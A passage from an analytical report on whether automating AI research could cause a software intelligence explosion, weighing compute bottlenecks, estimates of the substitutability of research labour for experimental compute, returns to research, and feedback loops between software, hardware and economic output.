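Tadepalli's model may also be too pessimistic in some respects. In it, people keep some share of the tasks at every level of technology, so it can't describe what happens if AI takes over research completely. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain on that one task, though some forecasters expect such judgement to drive most of the acceleration.

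The most serious omission has the opposite effect. The only compute in the model is inference compute, which supplies AI labour, so neither training compute nor experimental compute can run short. The simulation compares two limits on AI labour but does not model whether that labour would have enough chips to test its ideas. A related weakness is that Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 for σ from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for human researchers across research tasks. The nearest estimates measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, and they conflict on whether the two are substitutes at all.

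## How far research labour can replace experimental compute

However many AI researchers a lab has, it needs chips to test their ideas, because people can seldom tell whether a new training method will work without training models with it. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect research on fixed hardware to speed up only until the lab is getting as much as it can out of every experiment. They expect it to slow down after that, because later ideas are harder to find and take more experiments. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will design experiments far faster than researchers can run them.

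But researchers with more time can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale and stopping unpromising ones early. How far this can go depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute.

### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI quantified the objection in a post that Forethought quotes. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the value of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in a 2014 study of US manufacturing. They concluded that, at that value, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

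Forethought restates this with the CES formula, taking output to be the speed of software progress. It rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6 if labour and compute have equal weights. The table compares this with other values, and its third column also assumes equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two thirds of the weight on compute |
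|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | None | None |

Forethought also cites, second-hand, economists' estimates of ρ ranging from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, every value in that range implies a ceiling, from about 2 to about 100. None of the estimates comes from AI research, though, and manufacturing may be a poor guide. A factory gains little from building miniature washing machines, but AI labs routinely test ideas on small models.

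### What companies spend on experiments

The last column of the table is probably more realistic than the one before it, because AI companies spend more on research compute than on researchers. Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute 59% of the total. Anthropic looks similar. Epoch AI puts its total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which about $2.9 billion went on something other than compute. Even if all of that had been researchers' pay, the $4.1 billion of research compute would have been 59% of research spending. (Pay in the form of shares could lower that figure.)

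Denain and Wu found that most of this compute goes to work other than final training runs. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from publications, rumours and the outputs of better models. If so, this knowledge would replace some experimental compute.

The evidence that research labour can replace experimental compute is thin. Final training runs used more than twice as large a share of research compute at MiniMax as at OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. Excluding the final runs for MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its share from 22.6% to about 12%, although the total still includes the experiments for those models.

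### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' own choices. If chips get cheaper relative to pay and a company responds by buying far more chips per employee, chips must be a good replacement for people. If it keeps the old ratio, it must need the two together. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

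ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is pay and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is σ.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Pay figures come from financial statements where the companies published them, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at rental rates for the chips that each company probably had. Research compute is their weakest number, because they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

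This method estimates σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. A tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to pay was associated with a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If σ were 0.7, the rise would have been fivefold.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. As frontier models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them. They therefore replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for, which is proportional to K/T, where T is training compute. The equation gains a term:

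ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer reverses because the prices of compute and of experiments moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could substitute for labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If labour were a good substitute for these experiments, companies should have run fewer of them per employee, but the estimate suggests that the number hardly fell.

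This second finding depends heavily on the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments can never change, and Whitfill and Wu concede that their estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Holding training compute (T) fixed also fixes research compute (K), so only headcount can vary. A σ near zero then means that headcount barely responded to relative prices at a given size of training run. That is weak evidence about how easily labour can replace compute in research, because these were young companies hiring quickly for many reasons.

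The table shows how the two estimates change with the sample and method, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ using total research compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
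| Local wages as an instrument for relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 moves σ from above 1 to below it. This estimate reflects a critic's objection, which they accepted, that better algorithms get more out of each hour of chip time, so useful compute became cheaper even faster than rental prices suggest. If A doubled every eight months, companies were responding to a much larger change in price, and the same purchases imply a lower σ. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments avoids this problem because better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier runs equally.

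The true uncertainty is also larger than these standard errors. When Whitfill and Wu simulated plausible mistakes in their data, the standard errors on the main results rose to 0.66 and 0.42. With a standard error of 0.42, the manufacturing σ of 0.7 is just within two standard errors of the pessimistic estimate of −0.10, so even that estimate doesn't rule it out.

Critics also questioned whether AI companies minimise costs, as the method requires. Growing a workforce quickly is expensive, and large buyers of chips get discounts. Whitfill agreed that this would bias the estimate and that σ may change over time. An explosion could therefore begin and then stop as σ fell below 1.

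The one-third ratio now looks doubtful too. It comes from a report that $3 billion was spent on training and $1 billion on research, and Epoch AI finds it unclear what those figures cover. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs made up about a tenth of the total, whereas the ratio implies three quarters. A constant error would be harmless, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but the ratio has probably changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

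Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the pessimistic version when they first presented the results. They reasoned that if total compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. They acknowledged that this argument is far from decisive, because an extra variable can make a badly specified equation worse. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues focus on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and they think the answer is unclear.

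### Returns to research on fixed chips

Fixed compute weakens the feedback from better algorithms even if σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling. The threshold for r is then 1/(1−a), where a is the weight on compute. If a is two thirds, the threshold is 3.

OpenAI's growth allows a rough estimate of r. Its computing capacity about quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Tadepalli estimates that its research staff grew 2.4-fold a year. If compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third, research effort grew about 3.4-fold a year. If A tripled each year, r is about 0.90. With a fixed stock of chips, only labour's third of that counts, which gives 0.30, far below the 1 required for an explosion.

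Even if algorithmic progress had been faster, with A growing tenfold a year, r would be 1.9 before the correction and 0.63 after dividing by three. A would have had to grow about 38-fold a year for the corrected r to reach 1. The same correction lowers the central estimates of r for three areas of AI research from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. The true figures could be higher, because OpenAI also drew on outside research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly.

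In a later report, Forethought gives a more hopeful range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. It estimates about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had taken over the research. One difference is that Forethought also adjusts r upward for AI researchers becoming smarter, not just more numerous.

Experimental compute can also grow while hardware stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. A company with that split could roughly double its research compute by turning customers away, but it could do this only once and would lose the revenue. It could also move chips from running AI researchers to running their experiments.

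### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that A has no effect on how much compute an experiment needs. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, thinks this assumption undermines the whole objection. Research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so AI labour and the number of experiments can both grow on fixed hardware.

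How much this helps depends on how much the number of experiments grows as A rises. Suppose that a 1% rise in A increases AI labour by 1% and the number of experiments by x%. Substituting both into the research law gives the value that r must exceed for progress to keep accelerating in the long run. In the table, compute again has two thirds of the weight.

| x | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
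| 0 | Never, unless ideas get easier to find | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x is 1, both inputs double whenever A doubles, so research effort doubles too, whatever σ is. This shows a general weakness of arguments that rely on the CES formula alone. The formula gives the output from given inputs in a single period, but an explosion depends on how the inputs change from one period to the next. Whitfill and Wu's paper covers only the case where x is 0. They later agreed that σ matters much less if better algorithms also let researchers do more with the same experimental compute.

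The value of x is probably below 1. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run, and efficiency in training and in running models may improve at different rates. Many gains are also larger at greater scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that A grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Measured in doublings, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate. If that ratio applied to a lab whose experiments are mostly small, x would be about 0.44, and with σ below 1 the threshold for r would be about 2.3.

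If experiments have to stay close in size to frontier training runs, x is 0, and a lab with a fixed number of chips can't run more of them, however much its algorithms improve. Davidson replies that researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the lab's compute. The lab could also pause frontier development and study models of a fixed capability, which would take less compute to train with each algorithmic improvement. I find this plausible for research on efficiency. It would work less well for finding the next capability, because some behaviours and faults appear only in the largest models.

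### Scarcer frontier experiments, but no slowdown

Davidson also argues from history against the version of the objection in which algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

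The relevant figure may be the number of such experiments a leading lab can run itself, rather than the world total. The largest labs have been acquiring a growing share of the world's chips, so the number each can run may have fallen only a little. At OpenAI it may even have risen since 2024, because the company's capacity grew much faster than its largest training runs.

Another answer is that companies were hiring quickly. Suppose a lab's near-frontier experiments halved while its research labour grew tenfold. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, research effort would still have risen by 42%. Under the strict minimum rule, it would have halved if experiments were already the scarce input. The historical argument therefore counts against a σ near zero but barely against one of 0.7. If experiments had instead fallen to a tenth, effort would have dropped by 63% even with σ at 0.7. But researchers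 measure the growth of A so imprecisely that they might have missed a slowdown of that size too.

The historical record is a bigger problem for the view that raw compute is a strong complement to labour. Since the early 2010s, the compute available for experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by far fewer. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, were well below 1, chips would now be so plentiful relative to researchers that an extra chip would be worth very little, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share spent on wages shrinks instead. A strong bottleneck is consistent with this record only if the scarce input is large experiments, which kept getting more expensive while chips got cheaper.

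### Smarter researchers and new ways of working

Estimates from manufacturing cover the effect of adding more workers of the same kind, but AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast.

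With equal weights, a sixfold speed-up is impossible at σ = 0.7, even with unlimited labour, and at ρ = −0.2 it would take a hundredfold increase in ordinary staff. Eight guesses are very weak evidence, but there is a good reason to expect the quality of researchers to affect progress differently from their number. A researcher with better judgement gets more information out of each experiment, which acts like an increase in compute, while adding people of the same ability doesn't make each experiment more informative.

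Current models don't yet have this advantage. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests, and Owen and Bye's agents fell far short of a recent human method. A lab that relied on such agents today would waste much of its experimental compute. *TasteVal* (2026) is designed to measure this skill separately from programming. The AI system being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes the code. Each run is limited to 40 GPU-hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time, and the scores can be compared with those of human experts. If models come to score much higher with the same 40 GPU-hours, that would mean better judgement is replacing compute.

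Davidson takes from Charles Jones the argument that σ rises once producers have had time to reorganise. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to redesign AI research in days or weeks. But factories usually adapt by buying different equipment, which a lab with fixed chips can't do. Some of the redesign would also need experiments. For example, a lab that wanted to rely on much smaller tests would first have to use large runs to check that the small tests predict large-scale results.

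Davidson points out that labour can in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This wouldn't help in practice if the researchers themselves run on chips, since thinking through the arithmetic would take far more compute than running the experiment. But the possibility does show that a fixed negative ρ can't hold at every ratio of labour to compute.

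He also argues that AI research has several routes to progress, including scaffolding, better-designed experiments and model-generated data, and needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Labs would put their effort into whichever route made the best use of abundant labour. This seems right for the early part of an acceleration. Later, the preferred route's returns would diminish faster than usual because everyone would be working on it. The routes also share the same chips, and generating data, for example, takes a lot of inference compute.

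Finally, Davidson rejects low values of σ because of the ceilings they imply. He considers it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would fall short of thirtyfold. If compute and labour have equal weights, a ceiling of at least thirtyfold puts ρ between about −0.2 and 0. This range rests on his judgement and his conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do with today's chips. It also depends on the weights, since giving compute a weight of two thirds moves the ρ for a thirtyfold ceiling from about −0.2 to about −0.12.

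Across Davidson's range, the compute bottleneck would matter little at first. With 1,000 times as much labour, research would run 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, it would run 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

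### Measuring σ directly

Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways for AI companies to measure σ. The best but most expensive is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version uses AI agents as the labour. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

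The survey would help estimate the weights but provide little information about σ, because doubling labour alone has almost the same effect at σ = 0.7 as at σ = 1. Large changes in labour are far more informative, and AI agents make them feasible. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in agents would raise effort 3.7-fold at σ = 0.7 and tenfold at σ = 1.

Repeating the test with more compute would be better still. If σ is 0.7, a hundredfold increase in agents should produce a 3.7-fold gain on the original chips and a tenfold gain on ten times as many. If σ is 1, the gain should be tenfold in both cases. Such a test doesn't require data on pay or chip prices, or the assumption that companies minimise costs.

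Some of the tools for testing this already exist. In *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent does research on a fixed budget and decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. The budget covers only these activities, so a full test would also have to vary the number of agents.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents chose how much of their compute budget to use. Across 312 runs, those that used more of it tended to score higher than other runs with the same agent and model, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of their experiments, but with methods that needed less compute. This suggests that larger experiments helped, but nobody assigned the budgets at random, and an agent whose search is going well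 may simply keep using compute.

Even a randomised test could confuse a shortage of compute with the difficulty of dividing up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams with twice the resources may just make the same discovery twice. If a hundred agents achieve little more than ten, they may lack compute or be repeating each other's work. Giving them more compute would help distinguish these explanations, because it would relieve a shortage but not stop duplication.

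Small experiments also can't settle whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. The companies could investigate this with records they already have. For each idea they tested at several sizes, they could find the smallest experiment that would have predicted the result in a full-sized model, and check whether that minimum size has been growing as fast as their training runs.

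## Feedback loops between software, hardware and economic output

A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to get all its acceleration from software. In the wider economy, AI can also help engineers design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Each of these channels may slow down on its own because ideas get harder to find, but together they can still speed up.

### Two slow channels that accelerate together

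Davidson and colleagues work out when this happens in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. The simplest case has two channels. If S is the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, we can write their proportional growth rates as

growth of S = c·S^(−βS)·H^φS

growth of H = c·H^(−βH)·S^φH

where c is a constant. As in the research law, βS and βH measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents φS and φH are spillovers, the help that each channel gets from the other. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, for example, and better AI software helps chip designers.

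Suppose both values of β are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6. If hardware stops improving, each doubling of S lowers software's growth rate by 29%. If S and H double together, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas still lowers both growth rates by 29%, but the spillovers multiply the reduced rates by 1.52, leaving both 7% higher than before the doubling. The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes.

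| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, hardware fixed | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| Both channels, spillovers of 0.4 | 12 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Both channels, spillovers of 0.6 | 12 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 years. Growth explodes in this way whenever

βS·βH < φS·φH

The reason is that software growth speeds up only if hardware grows more than βS/φS times as fast as software, while hardware growth speeds up only if hardware grows less than φH/βH times as fast as software. Both can speed up at once only if βS/φS is smaller than φH/βH. In the example, hardware has to grow between 0.83 and 1.2 times as fast as software.

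Because the condition multiplies the two spillovers, the loop requires software to help hardware research and hardware to help software research. If software barely helped hardware research, with φH at 0.1, φS would have to exceed 2.5. If φH were zero, both channels would eventually slow down.

Davidson and colleagues extend the test to any number of channels. Cunningham and colleagues build on their result and draw the channels as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity. Acceleration sustains itself if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities exceeds 1. In the example, it is 1.1. If S and H each rise by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1% (0.5% from the channel's own level and 0.6% from the other's). A 1% rise would be enough to keep the growth rate steady.

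### Adding the rest of the economy

Davidson and colleagues' full model has four sectors: production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A, which here does not mean algorithmic efficiency). AI does a share f of the tasks in each sector.

To see how the loops combine, suppose that the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. Effort in software research then rises by fS percent, and software eventually improves by fS·rS percent. Hardware improves by fH·rH percent. Output rises by fY percent because AI does some of the work of producing it, and by a further fA·rA/(1−α) percent because other technology improves. Here 1−α is labour's share of output, and dividing by it allows for the extra buildings and machines that a richer economy accumulates. Better software, better hardware and more money for chips all increase AI labour again.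 Growth explodes if the increases add up to more than the original 1%:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5 and rA at 0.32. The sums in the table are also based on labour receiving two thirds of output.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 | At the threshold |
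| 13% in every sector | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 15% in every sector | 1.1 | Explosion in 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.5 | Explosion in 9 years |
| All software research, 5% in every other sector | 1.3 | Explosion within 6 years |

The last row is the paper's main simulation. Full automation of software research only just reaches the threshold, and 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.32 to the sum, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. Growth explodes sooner here than with 20% automation everywhere, even though the sum is lower, because software moves faster than the other sectors. The sum determines whether growth eventually explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each sector moves.

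The low thresholds depend heavily on hardware, which makes up two thirds of the sum when automation is equal everywhere. If rH were 3 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 18%, and the threshold for hardware research alone from 20% to 33%.

The 13% and 20% thresholds depend even more on the assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. Under that assumption, unlimited AI labour on a fifth of the tasks in hardware research could raise research effort without limit. At σ = 0.5, it could raise effort by at most 56%, and at σ = 0 by 25%. At either value, automating a fixed 20% of tasks could never cause an explosion. The automated share would have to keep rising fast enough to offset the drag from the remaining human tasks, as with Baumol's slow sectors. I would therefore take the thresholds as a sign of how strongly the loops reinforce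 one another, not as levels of automation to watch for.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects many estimates of r, the returns to research. Forethought's shorter research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), adds a later estimate for AI software.

| Field | r | Source |
|---|---|---|
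| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 | Forethought, from efficiency growth of 28% a year and growth in programmers of about 7% |
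| AI software, adjusted for fixed compute and new capabilities | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson and Houlden, cited by Forethought |
| AI training | 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | Tadepalli |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 | Davidson, cited by Forethought |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | About 7 | Davidson, cited by Forethought |
| Technology in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | Davidson and colleagues |

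Estimates for hardware are well above 1, but those for AI software are close to 1, and the adjustments made to them are larger than their distance from it. The longer Forethought report raises its software estimate by up to a factor of 2 because gains from better training methods multiply with those from fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster inference. It raises the estimate by up to another factor of 2 because new capabilities are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. The resulting range is about 1 to 4, which the report then cuts to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips.

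The first of these adjustments assumes that separate software gains multiply in full, which seems generous because some scaffolds add less to a stronger model. The reduction for fixed chips is also a judgement. Past researchers may have kept finding easy improvements only because each larger scale of training was new to them.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software quality took a month, each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

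### Three loops and their odds

Forethought's note estimates, for each of three feedback loops, the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in that loop. The estimates leave out regulation and any other deliberate slowdown.

| Loop | r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: AI improves algorithms, data and scaffolding | About 1, perhaps slightly more | 50% | |
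| Chip technology: AI designs better chips and the tools for making them | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production: AI and robots build more chips and chip factories | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The r for chip technology is a rough estimate. Forethought starts from 5, the historical value for all research inputs together, and multiplies by 60% to count only the part that depends on human thinking. This gives 3, which it doubles to 6 because better chips allow smarter models as well as more copies, then lowers to 4 because easy improvements run out. Some experts also think today's chip designs are approaching physical limits, which helps explain why the odds are only 65% despite an r of 4.

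The feedback loop in chip production depends on fewer assumptions about ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, so r starts at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of r. This matches Davidson and colleagues' sum when every loop is fully automated. Two loops that each have an r of 0.6 would slow down on their own but accelerate together.

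If the three probabilities were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one of the first two loops accelerates and a 96.5% chance that at least one of the three does. Forethought's combined odds are lower because the same fact could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra compute stopped making models smarter, both chip loops would weaken. These odds are judgements, and Forethought describes them as very rough.

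### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in A) > 1

Growth here is measured in natural logarithms. The calculation assumes that A and research effort have both tripled every year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in A, or 4.5 points for each doubling. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.154, so each index point has to add about 15% to research effort. Each doubling of A therefore has to produce models good enough to double research effort.

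Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives the 9%, since (ln 4)/16 is about 0.09. At that rate, doubling A would raise research effort by only 48%. Uplift would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

Several of the inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer.

| Change to the calculation | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
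|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| A grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much as extra compute does | 31% | 9% |
| Uplift affects only labour, with a third of the weight in research | 15% | 3% |

The growth rate used for A is probably the most serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, from a study of pretraining up to 2023, but they also list Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year for all of training, and the loop passes the test with that estimate.

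The third row matters because they expect each point's effect to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 could therefore be below the threshold even if the latest models are above it.

The last three rows make the loop look weaker. Research effort may have grown faster than threefold because labs now devote far more inference compute to coding. The 6.5 figure comes from the effect of training compute, so it is too high for A if many algorithms work well only at larger scale. Even if staff output has risen fourfold, that doesn't increase the supply of experimental compute.

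The calculation leaves out two other software loops. In one, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the first, so the two could pass the test together even if each failed alone. However, AI agents' gains in the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off early, which suggests that extra AI labour does not yet help much.

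The other omission is AI's improving judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments. *TasteVal* estimates that this skill doubles every 4.6 index points, or grows about 15% per point. It multiplies that rate by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI to get the effect on total research effort. If experiments took half of all spending and AI directed every one, better judgement would add about 7.5% per point, which together with the 9% would be just enough. But AI directs only some experiments today, and the reported uplift may already include part of the benefit.

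Cunningham and colleagues' economic loops can run through a single company's budget as well as through GDP. A better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on compute for training and research. With their numbers, the software loop supplies 0.56 of the 1 required. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, the economic loops would supply the remaining 0.44 as long as each index point raised the company's compute budget by about 4%.

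AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, or at least 7% for each of the 16 points. That would take the total past 1. But investors rather than customers finance most of the spending, a company can't always buy as many chips as it can afford, and revenue also grows because more people try AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calculation, partly because the loops are slower.

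### Where the loops break

Human population growth once followed a similar loop. More people had more ideas about growing food, and the extra food supported still more people. According to Forethought, the population took 140 years to double from 1760, 60 years from 1900 and 40 years from 1960. Growth then slowed, mainly because richer families chose to have fewer children. Food production could have supported faster growth, but extra food no longer led to more people.

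The link from AI research to the rest of the economy could break if AI got better mainly at improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable elsewhere. Only the narrow ones feed back into A, so algorithmic progress could accelerate while economic growth did not. They think this is most likely in fields where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. In Davidson and colleagues' sum, fS would be high and the other shares close to zero, so the total would be near 1 at best.

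Ord argues that even if such an explosion provided unlimited effective compute, it might not make today's kinds of models good at tasks whose results are hard to score.

So far AI has had little measured effect on most businesses. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

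Local politics can interrupt the loop between revenue and chips. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the research law, λ accounts for duplicated effort, but a large enough workforce can still achieve any pace of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could join the team at a robot factory and double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

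Trammell therefore caps useful research effort at the amount of work that researchers can carry out in parallel. Below that cap, useful effort equals the raw research inputs. The cap depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an early example.

Whether automated research explodes then depends on how fast the cap rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases. The table illustrates them using the research law with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2. The table assumes that AI labour doubles whenever A doubles and that the cap limits research from the start.

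| Growth in the cap when A doubles | Successive doublings of A, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | The usual explosion, after 41 months |
| 1.62-fold | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | A slower explosion, after 93 months |
| 1.41-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady growth with no explosion |

An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out if inputs are fixed. All the estimates of r come from periods when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly, and Trammell thinks the cap rarely mattered then.

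The time experiments take is one reason for a cap. Each step of a training run has to wait for the step before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten a run indefinitely. Faster chips can shorten each step, which gives hardware another way to help software research.

The need to coordinate also limits how much adding AI researchers can speed up progress. A million of them are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. After that, raising it further would be a research problem like any other.

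Researchers have barely studied how high the cap is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same fixed period. Comparing the groups would help separate the limits of parallel work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the cap can rise.

### The length of each cycle

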